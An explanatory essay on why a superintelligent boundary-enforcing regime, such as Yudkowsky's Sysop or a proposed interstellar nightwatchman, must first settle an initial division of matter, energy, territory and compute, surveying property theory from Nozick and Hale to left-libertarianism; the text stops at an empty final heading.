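# The Initial Division of Resources in Boundary-Enforcing AI Regimes

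## Regimes in which a superintelligence enforces boundaries

In a boundary-enforcing regime, a superintelligence (an AI system far more capable than any person or institution) prevents people from violating one another's boundaries and otherwise leaves them to their own choices. A boundary is a limit around a person, community or thing that others may not cross without consent. The AI system that detects and prevents violations is called the enforcer. No such regime exists, but writers on the long-term future have sketched versions since about 2000, usually hoping to get the protection a superintelligence could offer without letting it decide how people should live.

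An act that crosses a person's boundary is a violation only if that person has not consented to it. A surgeon and an attacker both cut through skin, so an enforcer that ignored consent would stop the operation as well as the assault. Many of these proposals also let communities set their own internal rules. An exit right is an enforced right to leave such a community. If a member of a strict religious settlement has an exit right and decides to leave, the enforcer stops the elders from holding her there.

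The proposals deal with four kinds of resource. Matter is material to build with, such as the rock and metal of an asteroid. Energy is power to run things, such as the light of a star. Territory is a place to occupy, such as a valley on Earth or another planetary system. Compute is the capacity to run computations, such as that of a data centre. Digital minds, which are software, need it to run. The initial division assigns all four to claimants, and enforcement starts from that assignment. A claimant is any person, community or other being with a right to a share.

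### From the night-watchman state to the Sysop

The political idea is older than its application to AI. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick defended a minimal state, usually called the night-watchman state, that protects people against force, theft and fraud, enforces their contracts, and does little else. He held that any more extensive state violates people's rights. On his view, a government may not force some citizens to help others or restrict people for their own good.

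Human states mostly enforce such rules after the event, through police and courts. A superintelligence that controlled the physical machinery through which people act could make forbidden acts impossible. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2001) described such a system in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, a design document for benevolent AI. He called it the Sysop, after the system operator of a computer network. The Sysop would serve as an operating system for all the matter in the Solar System. Programs on an ordinary computer use the hardware by sending requests to the operating system, which carries out the permitted ones and returns an error for the rest. People under a Sysop would act on the physical world in roughly the same way. They could do anything they liked with the mass they controlled, but anyone who tried to turn it into a laser aimed at a neighbour's house would get an "illegal operation" error.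 Yudkowsky conceded that this sounded like a child's fantasy, but used it to make the point that an all-powerful system need not be meddlesome.

Yudkowsky's examples of what a Sysop would refuse are killing someone, using more than one's share of the Solar System's resources, and uploading a person (moving a mind from brain to computer) against that person's will. In a March 2001 mailing-list message, *Re: How To Live In A Simulation*, he wrote that a person could live in an invented world and set aside most memories of the real one, but would have to keep enough of them to continue giving informed consent.

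Yudkowsky's argument for a single underlying system started from Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora*, in which most of humanity lives as software in independent "polises", each a community with its own operating system. He saw two ways for that arrangement to fail. If every community grows up around its own superintelligence, one of them eventually turns out to be an aggressor and consumes everybody who is not already behind impregnable defences. If defence always beats attack, a ruling class could create and torture trillions of victims inside its own polis, and no outsider could stop it. A common operating system would prevent both, while still allowing communities with very different rules. Yudkowsky wrote that if someone showed that neither problem existed, or that a Sysop would not help, he would no longer have a reason to expect one.

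Libertarian readers disliked the Sysop idea at once. Gordon Worley (2001), in *Sysop vs. Liberty*, complained that the Sysop would tell him what he could do with computing matter that his own machines had made, and said he would rather live free at the risk of destruction than safe in a cage. Yudkowsky's standing challenge to such critics was to name one concrete thing they should be able to do that a Sysop would not permit. Jim Fehlinger (2001), in *Re: Sysop vs. Liberty*, answered by asking whether a person could take his own computing matter and leave the Sysop for good, or whether all its clients could decide together to abandon it. Leaving the Sysop differs from an exit right, which lets a person leave a community while keeping the enforcer's protection. Yudkowsky replied the same night that a "Sysop-free" departure could happen only in a catastrophe large enough to break the whole scenario,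 and that torture might then return to the universe. He did not say whether anyone could leave a Sysop that was working properly.

By December 2001 he had stopped promoting the idea. In *Re: The Politics of Dancing* (2001) he wrote that readers kept seeing the Sysop as a tribal chief who grants favours, that the Sysop scenario was only one possible outcome under certain assumptions, and that they should consider it "junked". But he was giving up on explaining the scenario more than on the reasoning behind it, and a few months later he defended the idea again under the name "intelligent substrate".

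### What the early texts say about shares

In the main text of *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky imagined everyone then alive, about six billion people, choosing between staying on Earth and uploading with "a six-billionth share of the Solar System". Present wealth would not count, since a superintelligence with advanced manufacturing would not care how much money anyone had. He also thought it fair to leave Earth to those who preferred an unenhanced human life, provided their share of humanity was at least as large as Earth's share of the Solar System's mass, which is very small.

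In a footnote, Yudkowsky extended the division to deal with digital people, who could copy themselves so fast that redividing everything whenever a new person appeared would leave everyone destitute within moments. He proposed dividing the available mass once, among the humans alive at the time, and tracking property rights from then on. Anyone who wanted to create a new citizen would first have to hand over a "Minimum Living Space", perhaps enough computing power to run that citizen at full speed until the end of the universe. A participant in the thread *Re: Transparency and IP* (2000) had already suggested much the same condition for having a child. Yudkowsky offered the scheme only to show that the copying problem could be solved, and he gave no argument for equal shares over other divisions.

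Wei Dai raised the general question in May 2002, but the discussion did not pursue it. His *Post Singularity Earth* (2002) listed four situations that might follow the arrival of superintelligence: a single superintelligence that does not reproduce, several that get along, several that compete violently, and several that compete without violence. Three days later he remarked that members of the mailing list could discuss how a Sysop should allocate resources among its "users". Eugen Leitl quoted the remark in his reply but discussed the resources needed to run the Sysop itself. Yudkowsky demanded numbers. Leitl reasoned that the Sysop would need something like a warden for each person, smarter than that person and able to predict the consequences of each action in real time. He estimated that it would use not much less than 90 percent of all available resources.

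Yudkowsky disputed the model but was willing to grant the figure. In his reply of 20 May he supposed a Solar System that could hold 10^52 bytes for its citizens, of which the Sysop's overhead would leave 10^51. That felt to him more like a 2 percent loss than a 90 percent one. Two percent is about right if the loss is measured in orders of magnitude (51 instead of 52), but someone who wants as many bytes as possible would still lose 90 percent of them.

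Neither man took up Dai's question in these replies, but Yudkowsky did cite persistent private property, with no need to rush to consume every resource in reach, as part of the justification for having such a system. In answer to Leitl's point about prediction, he also wrote that an action that violates someone else's will should be easy to detect because it requires "the manipulation of someone else's private property".

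### Boundaries as a minimal morality

Twenty years later, Andrew Critch (2022) gave a more abstract version of the idea of a limit that others must not cross. *«Boundaries», Part 1* defines a boundary as a layer that physically or cognitively separates a living system from its environment, and whose location is not entirely a matter of that system's judgement. Critch's examples include a cell membrane, a person's skin, a fence around a family's yard, a firewall and a national border. Boundaries often come with a protocol for crossing them. In a culture with a norm against uninvited touching, for example, an employee who wants to hug his boss has to ask first.

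Critch, an AI researcher, wanted the concept of boundaries mainly to fill a gap in bargaining theory, but he also tied it to AI risk. He wrote that whether AI causes human extinction depends heavily on whether the boundaries of human bodies and minds hold, along with those around the territories and computer networks that civilisation relies on. Jan Kulveit objected in a comment that biologists and neuroscientists had understood the importance of boundaries for years. Critch agreed and limited his claim of novelty to fields such as economics and game theory.

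David Dalrymple, a researcher who writes as davidad, took up the concept for a more directly moral purpose. He wanted to use it to formalise a small set of injunctions: do no harm, do not disrespect autonomy and, at the most ambitious, do not exclude humans from cooperation. This is a minimal morality. It contains no account of the good life and consists mainly of things an AI system must not do to people. The work involves locating the boundaries that matter in a model of the world and then protecting them. To locate them, researchers have looked to the Markov blanket, a set of variables that statistically separates the inside of a system from the outside. Anyone who knows the state of the blanket learns nothing more about the inside by looking at the outside. Protecting boundaries would not by itself secure everything people need from a safe AI. Clean air and water, for instance, would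 probably need their own specifications.

Such a specification is narrower than a plan for governing a society. An enforcer would still need something like it, because a machine that prevents violations needs a precise criterion for what counts as one.

### Enforcement between the stars

The most detailed recent proposal for an enforcer is *A nightwatchman on every probe* (26 August 2026), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. It develops a passing suggestion in the space-governance supplement to *AI 2040*, a plan by the AI Futures Project. Galaxies are so far apart that if an aggressor conquers an inhabited one, its neighbours may not learn of it for millions of years, and they may well prefer to strengthen their own defences over spending resources on punishment. Enforcement therefore has to be local and come before the violation.

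Both of Yudkowsky's worries about the polises reappear here at a larger scale. Forethought argues that a single rogue star system could harm the rest even if every system could defend itself perfectly. It might burn up resources racing to claim as much of space as possible. It might trigger a physical catastrophe such as vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of empty space that would spread at the speed of light and destroy all matter in its path. Or it might create suffering on an astronomical scale behind defences that nobody could breach. With billions of galaxies drifting apart culturally, even a tiny chance of this in each star system makes it nearly certain to happen somewhere.

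The remedy is to require every probe that leaves the Solar System to carry a superintelligent nightwatchman. The nightwatchman would enforce a universal code that requires respect for property rights and bans destroying the universe or creating astronomical suffering. Beyond the code, the inhabitants of each system would govern themselves as they wished. The nightwatchman could also enforce contracts for parties who asked it to. Suppose Earl on Earth agrees to devote some resources to what Andy in the Andromeda galaxy values, and Andy promises the same in return. Without local enforcement, Andy could cheat for two million years before Earl found out. Forethought tentatively suggests that the nightwatchman could also collect taxes for public goods such as scientific research, which Nozick's state is not permitted to do.

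To enforce the code, Forethought's nightwatchman would have to keep a decisive strategic advantage in its colony, meaning a lead in power that no inhabitant could overcome. It would audit the use of compute and monitor both the build-up of industry and the creation of new superintelligences, making sure that each new one either shared its aims or lacked the means to interfere. No further probe could leave the system without a copy of the nightwatchman on board, so the arrangement would spread wherever people settled.

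Legitimate authorities could send the nightwatchmen updates after launch. If everyone voted for a new prohibition, nightwatchmen everywhere would adopt it, and if someone discovered a new way to destroy the universe, all of them would be told to watch for it. Forethought acknowledges that a code that is too broad or too hard to change could permanently end moral progress, while one that is too narrow or too easy to change encourages people to rewrite it for their own ends. It also acknowledges that a bug common to all nightwatchmen would endanger every colony at once, and that nobody can build a perfectly reliable system today. Forethought expects that provably secure AI with a precisely limited remit will eventually be possible, and says it would probably oppose its own proposal if it is not.

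Forethought deliberately leaves much open, because it intends the nightwatchman as a platform on which many systems of government could run. It does not settle how people would decide on prohibitions or choose which public goods to fund, or what mixture of democracy, markets and advice from wise AI systems should determine the use of space resources. Respect for property rights, however, is part of the code that every probe would carry from the start.

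## Why boundaries cannot be drawn before resources are divided

An enforcer cannot protect property, or enforce the more general rule that nobody may use what belongs to another without consent, without information about who owns what. Let D be the initial division, so that D(r) is the holder of resource r. When a person uses r, the enforcer has to check whether D(r) is someone else and, if so, whether that holder has agreed, which it cannot do without a value for D(r). Changing D can therefore turn a permitted act into a violation, even if the act itself stays the same.

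### Ana, Ben and the sunlight

Suppose 100 units of sunlight reach a stretch of land each day. Ana wants to catch all of it with solar collectors and use it for computing. Ben wants all of it to fall on a forest. They do not trade, and an enforcer stops each from using light that belongs to the other.

| Initial division (Ana/Ben) | Light for Ana's computing | Light on Ben's forest | Ana catches a 60th unit |
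|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 50 | 50 | Violation |
| 90/10 | 90 | 10 | Permitted |
| 0/100 | 0 | 100 | Violation |
| Whoever uses it first (Ana) | 100 | 0 | Permitted |
| Whoever uses it first (Ben) | 0 | 100 | Violation |

The enforcer prevents violations in all five worlds, but the forest gets all the light in one and dies in another. If Ana is a digital mind who runs on compute powered by the light, the 0/100 division kills her without anyone crossing a boundary. The enforcer would even stop her from taking one of Ben's units to save herself.

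Economic efficiency gives no reason to choose one of these worlds over another. An outcome is Pareto efficient if nobody can become better off without someone else becoming worse off. Ana and Ben each always want more light, so any change in the amounts they get makes one of them worse off, and all five outcomes are efficient. To prefer one, a person needs some further standard, such as fairness or the total value of what the light produces, and the rule against use without consent does not provide one.

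A rule that gives light to whoever uses it first still divides the light, because it assigns each unit by date of first use instead of by number. It also requires deciding whether leaving light to fall on trees counts as using it.

### The argument in law and philosophy

The argument is at least a century old. Robert Hale (1923), in *Coercion and Distribution in a Supposedly Non-Coercive State*, used it against laissez-faire, the doctrine that government should leave the economy alone. The economist Thomas Nixon Carver had written that a government protecting property only prevents non-owners from using force against owners. Hale replied that the law forbids non-owners from even peacefully handling the owner's property. Ben uses no force against Ana when his trees absorb light that belongs to her, but an enforcer protecting her share would still have to stop them.

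Hale traced the effects of this restraint on the labour market. Although no law forbids a penniless man to eat, property law forbids him to eat any particular food or farm any particular land without the owner's consent. He therefore works for an employer, largely on the employer's terms. Hale thought that transferring control of a factory from its owner to public officials or a union would change who exercised the constraint that government helps to enforce, but not the amount of constraint.

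Matt Zwolinski, a philosopher broadly sympathetic to markets, objects that Hale's reasoning also applies to bodies. In *Are Markets Coercive?* (2026), a post on his blog Bleeding Heart Libertarian, he argues that by the same logic, someone who refuses to donate a kidney is coercing the dying patient who needs it. If coercion is everywhere, he argues, the concept cannot be used to identify the arrangements that deserve criticism. He prefers to grant that property restricts people's options and ask how much each restriction matters. He worries more about a company town than about a competitive labour market with a decent safety net.

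This is a good objection to anyone who uses Hale to condemn property as such. But Hale wrote that calling an act coercive does not condemn it. The case of Ana and Ben relies only on his description of enforcing a division as restraining everyone except the holder, which Zwolinski accepts.

In *Freedom and Money*, the philosopher G. A. Cohen opposed Isaiah Berlin's view that poverty deprives people of the means to use their freedom but not of the freedom itself. In a passage that Philosophy, et cetera's *Cohen on money* (2006) reproduces, he describes a distribution of property as a distribution of rights of interference. If A owns a thing and B does not, A may use it undisturbed, while B can normally expect someone to stop him if he tries. B might get away with it under human police, but a superintelligent enforcer that worked as intended would always stop him, so the initial division would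 determine what each person could physically do.

In *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960), the economist Ronald Coase argued that conflicts of this kind are reciprocal. He cited an English court case in which a confectioner's machinery disturbed a doctor in the consulting room next door. Letting the machinery run would harm the doctor and stopping it would harm the confectioner, so the court had to decide which of them could harm the other. Likewise, any light that Ana's collectors take to power her computers is lost to Ben's trees, and vice versa. Neither of them is trespassing until someone has settled who has the right to the light.

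In *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (1972), the legal scholars Guido Calabresi and Douglas Melamed argued that a legal system must first decide who gets a right, which they called an entitlement, because otherwise the stronger party wins. The system must then decide how to protect the entitlement. Under a property rule, anyone who wants it has to buy it at a price the holder accepts. Under a liability rule, others may take it if they pay damages that a court sets. If the entitlement is inalienable, the holder cannot sell it even to a willing buyer. "No crossing without consent" is a property rule, so a regime that adopts it has already chosen one form of protection.

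### What trade can change

Coase is better known for what he wrote about trade. Suppose Ana and Ben can now bargain at no cost and both have plenty of credits. A unit of light is worth 3 credits to Ana and 2 to Ben. Ana can always offer Ben more than he would lose, so she ends up with all the light, however it was first divided. If they share the gain equally, the price is 2.5 credits a unit. In the table, each person's position is the value of the light they use, plus any credits they receive for light they sell, minus any they pay for light they buy.

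| Initial division (Ana/Ben) | Ana and Ben without trade | Ana and Ben after trade |
|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 150 and 100 | 175 and 125 |
| 90/10 | 270 and 20 | 275 and 25 |
| 0/100 | 0 and 200 | 50 and 250 |

The total after trade is always 300, and the light always goes to computing. But Ben does ten times as well under the 0/100 division as under the 90/10 one. Coase stressed that people cannot trade rights until someone has established who holds them.

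The result also depends on Ana having 250 credits to pay in the bottom row. If the initial division covers everything of value and leaves her with nothing, she cannot buy the light, and it stays on the forest even though she values it more. The value of additional wealth also might not stay constant at a cosmic scale. In a comment on Critch's essay on boundaries, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo doubted that people's utility would be roughly proportional to money when superintelligences are deciding what to do with the universe's resources. If utility is not proportional to money, the initial division may change how people use the light as well as who pays for it.

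The second welfare theorem in economics is a more general result about starting points. Under this theorem, a society can reach any Pareto-efficient outcome by choosing a suitable initial division and then letting people trade in competitive markets. The theorem assumes a continuity condition, convex preferences (people like a mixture of two equally good bundles of goods at least as much as either bundle) and convex production (roughly, no advantage from sheer scale). Under these conditions, every efficient outcome has a set of prices at which anything a person would prefer to their own bundle costs more than that bundle. If everyone starts with just enough to afford their bundle, nobody can buy anything they would prefer.

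Economists often welcome the theorem because it means a government can redistribute first and leave the rest to markets. It is less reassuring for a boundary-enforcing regime, because markets can sustain an efficient outcome in which Ana has almost everything or one in which she has almost nothing, and the initial division determines which they produce.

Perrier (2026), in *Post-AGI Economies*, asks whether the theorem still works once some participants are AI systems more capable than the institutions that govern them. The paper, dated June 2026, lists seven conditions for the standard proof. Prices that support the outcome must exist, which the classical theorem secures through convexity. The other six are new:

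- Institutions must settle whose welfare counts.
- They must assign and protect any right that no quantity of goods could replace.
- Some AI systems may choose as if they had different preferences in different settings, and institutions need a stable rule for which preferences count.
- Nobody may manipulate other people's preferences between the redistribution and the trading.
- Institutions must govern self-modification, copying and merging wherever these affect the outcome.
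- They must be able to verify that the outcome they get is the one they intended.

These conditions are necessary for the standard method of proof, but Perrier does not rule out other methods. The paper also shows that departures from convexity can average out in a population so large that each member is negligible, though this would help less in a future with a few enormous claimants.

The condition on irreplaceable rights matters most for boundaries. Suppose no payment could make up for losing the right not to have one's mind altered. Prices and transfers could not supply this right to someone who lacks it, so institutions would have to assign it directly. If Perrier is right, the initial division would have to cover more than matter and energy.

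### Boundaries around bodies only

An enforcer could ban murder, torture and forced labour without deciding who gets the sunlight. Each human already has exactly one body, so bodies do not need to be divided, and almost everyone accepts rights against assault. But protecting only bodies would not settle the dispute between Ana and Ben, and even the boundary of a body involves claims on other things.

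Pollution is the standard difficulty. Sobel (2012), in *Backing Away from Libertarian Self-Ownership*, imagines a pollutant that comes from driving, flying, mowing lawns and making toasters. It only makes people itch once a year, in proportion to how much lands on their skin. If letting it land on someone is as strictly forbidden as taking their kidney, much of the world's industry and transport, and perhaps most uses of fire, would have to stop. Nozick saw this problem and proposed that people may cross a boundary if they compensate the person inside it. In Calabresi and Melamed's terms, this is a liability rule, and someone other than the holder of the right has to set the price.

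Sobel finds Nozick's answer and later libertarian answers inadequate, and thinks defenders of self-ownership do better to weigh how serious each crossing is. An enforcer could do this by setting a threshold, but the threshold would divide use of the air between people who want to emit pollutants and people who don't want to be exposed to them. A threshold of zero would let anyone veto anyone else's smoke, while a high one would leave polluters largely free to emit it. Sobel adds that libertarians cannot comfortably appeal to custom to decide which crossings count, because redistributive taxes, which they regard as violations of property, are also customary.

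Bodies also need energy. Someone who put a large enough sunshade above a village could freeze its inhabitants without touching them. The enforcer must either treat this as an attack on their bodies, which gives the villagers a claim to some of the sunlight, or let them freeze because nobody has crossed their boundaries.

The problem is worse for a digital mind, which has no physical boundary such as skin. If an enforcer protected only the mind's stored file, the owner of the data centre could switch the mind off forever. To protect the running program, the enforcer has to reserve some compute and power for it, even if the owner objects. A human body's metabolism puts rough limits on what it needs, but the same program can run quickly or a thousand times more slowly, so the enforcer also has to decide how much to reserve.

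### Boundaries found in nature

Skin and cell membranes exist whether or not anyone recognises them. If an enforcer could find all the boundaries that matter by observation, perhaps with the Markov blankets described earlier, nobody would have to choose an initial division.

A Markov blanket shows where a system ends, but the sunlight in the example falls outside both Ana and Ben, so their blankets do not determine how much each may take in. There are also too many boundaries in nature to protect them all. Cells, trees, households and countries have boundaries, often one inside another, and a tapeworm's boundary is as real as its host's. In a published dialogue with a writer called Chipmonk, davidad agreed that he mainly meant the boundaries around humans, to some degree those around plants and animals, and perhaps those around nations and institutions. That ranking comes from a moral view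 about who matters, which cannot be derived from statistics alone.

Boundaries also move. Critch describes wars as disputes over violations of existing boundaries and over where new ones will run. The borders on any given day are partly the result of earlier conquests. An enforcer that protected the boundaries it found would make the latest conquests permanent, so its designers would affect who gained by choosing when it started.

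In Chipmonk's view, other agents are sovereign to an observer only to the extent that the observer lacks information about their internal state. Someone who had a detailed scan of a person's brain and could simulate it would no longer find a boundary there. A superintelligent enforcer might be in that position. davidad suggested that an AI system could use boundaries to identify humans and then decide to treat them as players in a cooperative game, even if it could model them well enough to see them as mere background characters. He said he had not thought much about this.

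Critch used boundaries more modestly, to fix the starting point of bargaining. Theories of bargaining usually need a disagreement point, which is what each party gets if the talks fail. John Nash's solution, the best known, selects the deal that maximises (u_A − d_A)(u_B − d_B), where u is what each party gets from the deal and d is their disagreement point. For Ana and Ben, this gives the after-trade figures in the second table.

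Critch observes that d is often unstable, because what people do during a negotiation can change what happens if it fails. Someone who makes an unacceptable threat in a business meeting may be arrested. If law and custom protect people's homes, each party has a secure place to return to, and d becomes roughly constant.

This is a good account of what boundaries do for bargaining, and a reliable enforcer would make the fallback very secure, but neither determines what the fallback contains. If Ana walks away from the talks about sunlight, she has 150 credits' worth, 270 or nothing, depending on the initial division. Critch would look for the fallback in a physical membrane or an existing social convention. Failing that, he would ask what the parties would have agreed to behind a veil of ignorance, without knowing which of them they would turn out to be. Membranes and conventions tend to favour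 whoever already holds the resources. The veil of ignorance is a theory of fair division, so anyone who relies on it still has to decide how to divide resources fairly, which boundaries were supposed to make unnecessary.

Vladimir Nesov, another AI researcher, pointed out in a comment that people might also bargain over the fallback. If those talks broke down, the conflict would escalate, and further bargaining might start from a less comfortable position. A regime that prevents escalation ends this process, which benefits those favored by the initial division.

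### Leaving resources unowned

An enforcer might instead protect people and let anyone use everything else, with no right to exclude others. This is attractive for space, which has no owners to dispossess.

Suppose Ana puts up a collector. If Ben may take it down, the light goes to whoever builds and dismantles faster. If he may not, Ana has a protected claim to the collector and, in practice, to the light that falls on it. Protecting bodies has a similar effect on land. Ana can hold a spot by standing on it, because Ben cannot push her off without violating her boundary. In each case, the enforcer ends up backing a division that speed, strength or position has produced.

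*Scanlon contra libertarianism* (Bertram 2011) describes the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's proposal for a right that falls between no ownership and full ownership. Scanlon imagines marauders who steal a farmer's crops in a world without a state. He thinks they wrong the farmer even if nobody has property rights there. In his view, people may act on the things around them to preserve and improve their lives, as long as they do not encroach on others' ability to do the same. Bertram agrees that this right is strong enough to exclude the marauders and much narrower than legal ownership, which includes powers such as leaving things to one's heirs.

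Craig Duncan, commenting on Bertram's post, asked what counts as encroachment. Suppose a man makes his living trading bananas until a better farmer undercuts him. The man is worse off, but even Duncan, who is not a libertarian, would call this legitimate competition. A libertarian can explain why, because the newcomer has not touched the man's property. Anyone defining encroachment without mentioning property needs another explanation, which Duncan hoped was possible but did not offer. The case of Ana and Ben is harder still, because each would improve their life by using the light and would encroach on the other by doing so. Still, Scanlon's proposal shows that an initial division could consist of much weaker rights than full ownership.

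### Joint ownership with a veto

Cohen (1986), in *Self Ownership*, observed that great inequality readily follows if people own themselves and also own unequal shares of natural resources. He then considered what happens if people own themselves but own everything else jointly, so that nobody may use anything without everybody's agreement.

His example, which he later included in *Self-Ownership, Freedom, and Equality* (1995), has two people, Able and Infirm. Able can produce goods from the land, while Infirm can produce nothing. Because Infirm can veto Able's use of the land, he can demand part of the product. Able's talent does not in itself earn him a larger part, since production requires Infirm's consent as much as Able's work. The results can be fairly equal without anyone owning anyone else's abilities.

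The drawback is that Able can do almost nothing without Infirm's permission. Cohen accepted that this leaves Able's ownership of himself largely formal. But he replied that libertarians who object to this still regard a worker without property as owning himself, even though that worker also needs an owner's permission to do nearly anything.

If people hold a veto, an enforcer must decide what happens when they fail to agree. Suppose Ana and Ben own the light jointly and can trade on the same terms as before. If the enforcer shades the land until they reach a deal, neither gets anything without one, and an equal division of the gains gives them 150 credits each. If the light falls where it always has until they agree, the forest gets all of it, and an equal division of the gains gives Ana 50 and Ben 250, the same as if Ben had owned all the light. A veto over active use therefore favours people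 who want things left alone.

Any one of the billions of joint owners could also forbid everyone else to eat or breathe. The designers would have to make exceptions for food, air and somewhere to stand, and each exception would assign a resource to someone. Joint ownership is itself a demanding initial division, even though it avoids separate shares.

### How far the argument reaches

An enforcer cannot settle a conflict over a particular resource until it has an assignment of that resource or a rule that generates one. The assignment may be partial or temporary, and it may come from a lottery or a vote. But a boundary scheme need not divide all resources first. A ban on torture, for example, does not depend on who owns the Andromeda galaxy. "Before" in the section title refers to the order of reasoning, since a regime could protect people's bodies on its first day and divide the asteroids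 a century later.

An enforcer needs to know who owns what before it can enforce boundaries, even if property exists before any government or enforcer. Many people believe it does, and they may be right. The initial division would then be something to discover rather than invent, but people who believe in natural property rights disagree about what it is.

The choice is easy to miss, mainly because words like "theft" and "trespass" already assume that someone has made it. Nobody has deliberately hidden it, and Yudkowsky wrote down a six-billionth share in the main text of his proposal. A regime whose designers never discuss shares still has to decide on its first day whether to stop Ana's collectors, and it will probably decide by checking a land registry or who is already in possession. An auditor who later looked only for violations would find none, however unequal the division.

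The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who defends boundaries, acknowledges this gap. In *Being nicer than Clippy* (2024), he describes liberal ethics as dividing the world into regions that properly belong to different people, who then leave one another alone. He asks when exactly something becomes "someone's" and whether wild animals have rights to their territory, but says he has no settled answer. He also does not claim that liberalism is a fully "neutral arbiter".

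Carlsmith also describes a much larger version of the sunlight problem, involving a law-abiding group of people who mainly want to make paperclips. They work hard, deal honestly and gradually gain control of most of the future's resources, while everyone else lives safely on ample land of their own. Nobody has violated a boundary. Carlsmith still thinks that turning almost all reachable resources into paperclips would be a catastrophic waste, though a very different kind of wrong from murder or theft.

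He also points out that distant galaxies are not "ours" in any meaningful sense, and compares the contest for them to two countries racing to settle uninhabited territory. An enforcer could forbid the race until everyone agreed on how to divide the galaxies. While it lasted, the ban would give people who wanted the galaxies left untouched everything they asked for and leave people who wanted to use them with nothing.

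## Equal shares for every person

The most obvious way to divide the galaxies, or Ana and Ben's sunlight, is to give everyone an equal share. Yudkowsky assumed such a division without arguing for it. Political philosophers have argued for it, mostly with land on Earth in mind, but their argument applies at least as well to stars and asteroids.

The argument for equal shares starts from the fact that nobody made the natural world. Nobody can claim the metal in an asteroid or the light of a star the way a carpenter can claim a chair she built, so nobody starts with a better claim to such things than anyone else. Dividing them equally takes away nothing that anyone already owned, and a person who wants more than an equal share must justify it to everyone else.

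### Left-libertarianism

Left-libertarian philosophers have developed this argument furthest. They hold that each person fully owns their body and mind, as Nozick thought, but that natural resources belong to everyone in some egalitarian way. Peter Vallentyne's primer *Left-libertarianism* lists early advocates, including Hugo Grotius (1625), Thomas Paine, and the American reformer Henry George (1879).

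In *Why Left-Libertarianism Is Not Incoherent, Indeterminate, or Irrelevant*, Vallentyne, Steiner and Otsuka define a natural resource as something that has no moral standing and that no agent other than God has transformed. Almost all the matter, energy and territory beyond Earth fits this definition. Compute does not fit because people build the machines, although the silicon and power they use began as natural resources.

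The three philosophers allow that talented people might plausibly claim a larger part of what a society produces, since they contribute more to producing it. They think talent is a much weaker reason for owning more of what nobody produced, such as the Andromeda galaxy.

Steiner (2009), in *Left Libertarianism and the Ownership of Natural Resources*, argues that every other question about property depends on how natural resources are first divided. A person's title to a chair is only as good as the title to the wood, which depends on the title to the land where the tree grew. Every object is made from existing materials, so the chain always ends at something nobody made. Steiner concludes that once people have claimed everything, all owners of natural resources should pay the value of what they own into a global fund, in which each person has an equal share. The fund could pay a basic income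 or give each person capital at the start of adult life. Steiner regards the payment as redress, because people who hold more than an equal share keep others from using resources those others would otherwise be free to use.

Jan Narveson, a libertarian philosopher, denies that equality follows from freedom. In an exchange on the website of Liberty Fund (2013), Vallentyne quotes him as writing that if the earth is open to free people to exploit, it does not follow that anyone is entitled to some of it. Vallentyne disagrees, but he grants that radical right-libertarianism and radical left-libertarianism are both compatible with the greatest equal freedom from interference. He writes that the hard part is justifying one set of rights over another. The joint paper also treats equal ownership of natural resources as a principle that does not follow from self-ownership. A regime could therefore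 protect everyone's body and mind perfectly and still have no reason to divide the asteroids equally, unless its designers also accepted the argument that asteroids should be shared equally because nobody made them.

### Taking and paying

Equal ownership can take other forms than the joint ownership with a veto that Cohen considered. Vallentyne, in *Left-Libertarianism as a Promising Form of Liberal Egalitarianism*, would let people take unowned resources without asking, as long as they compensate others for anything beyond their fair share. In Calabresi and Melamed's terms, this is a liability rule, so an enforcer following it would have to assess and collect payments as well as stop trespassers.

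Vallentyne presents the payment as an interpretation of John Locke's proviso, which says that whoever takes something unowned must leave enough, and as good, for others. Nozick read the proviso as requiring only that nobody end up worse off than if the thing had stayed unowned. Suppose ten people could claim an asteroid, but nobody will mine it while it is unowned because anyone else could carry off the ore. Ana would make 100 credits from owning it, and the next-highest bidder in an auction would drop out at 60.

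On Nozick's reading, Ana can take the asteroid without paying anyone and keep all 100 credits, because it would otherwise have gone unused. On the equal-share reading, she owes its competitive value of 60 credits, split equally among all ten people. Her own share is 6, so she pays the others 54 and keeps 46 of the 100. Vallentyne sees little reason why the person who happens to claim something first should get all the benefit left over after bare compensation. He also wants the condition to hold continuously, so a division that began fairly can become unfair when new people arrive.

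### Equal value or equal opportunity for welfare

Left-libertarians disagree about what the shares should equalise. Henry George and Steiner want shares of equal market value. Otsuka (2006), in *How to be a Libertarian without being Inegalitarian*, wants shares that let each person reach the same level of welfare, so someone with a disability who needs more resources to live equally well would get a larger share. Vallentyne sides with Otsuka, because shares of equal market value don't compensate for differences in genes or upbringing and can leave people with radically unequal prospects.

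Otsuka's principle equalises opportunities and leaves people to live with the consequences of their choices. He imagines two equally healthy and capable men, Adrian and Bruce, who start adult life with equally valuable shares. Adrian works, saves and invests, while Bruce relaxes on the beach and spends what he has. Otsuka would take nothing from Adrian at the end of the year, because Bruce could have been as rich and has already had the leisure that Adrian gave up.

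Otsuka argues that giving disabled people larger shares need not involve forced labour. He describes an island where disabled people own all the beaches and able-bodied people own the farmland. The farmers want to swim, so they voluntarily trade food for access to the sea. He concedes that the scheme fails if the farmers want nothing beyond their own subsistence, because they then have no reason to trade. This difficulty would mostly disappear if machines could farm for anyone who owned enough land and energy.

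A critic in the Mises Review, a libertarian publication, objects that Otsuka's scheme nearly destroys the worth of self-ownership for people who are not disabled or short of talent. They would still own themselves, but might have too little else to make much use of it. Crooked Timber's *Libertarianism without inequality* (2003), a blog post about Otsuka's book, adds that his proviso requires people to know a great deal before they take anything. It also suggests that egalitarians get nearly everything they want from his reconciliation and libertarians almost nothing. The joint paper embraces the label "proud, card-carrying liberal egalitarians", so the last complaint is not a problem for it. The demand for knowledge is a more serious objection. A superintelligence could gather far more information than a settler on a frontier, but to apply Otsuka's principle it would have to judge how well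 each person's life could go and compare the results, which is much more intrusive than guarding boundaries.

Steiner proposes a way to address unequal abilities without measuring anyone's welfare. He counts the genetic information parents pass on as a natural resource, since it descends from creatures that were not people. Parents of genetically fortunate children would pay into the global fund, giving other parents more to spend on developing their children's abilities. He refuses to pool the abilities themselves, because that would force able people to work for others.

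### Dworkin's auction

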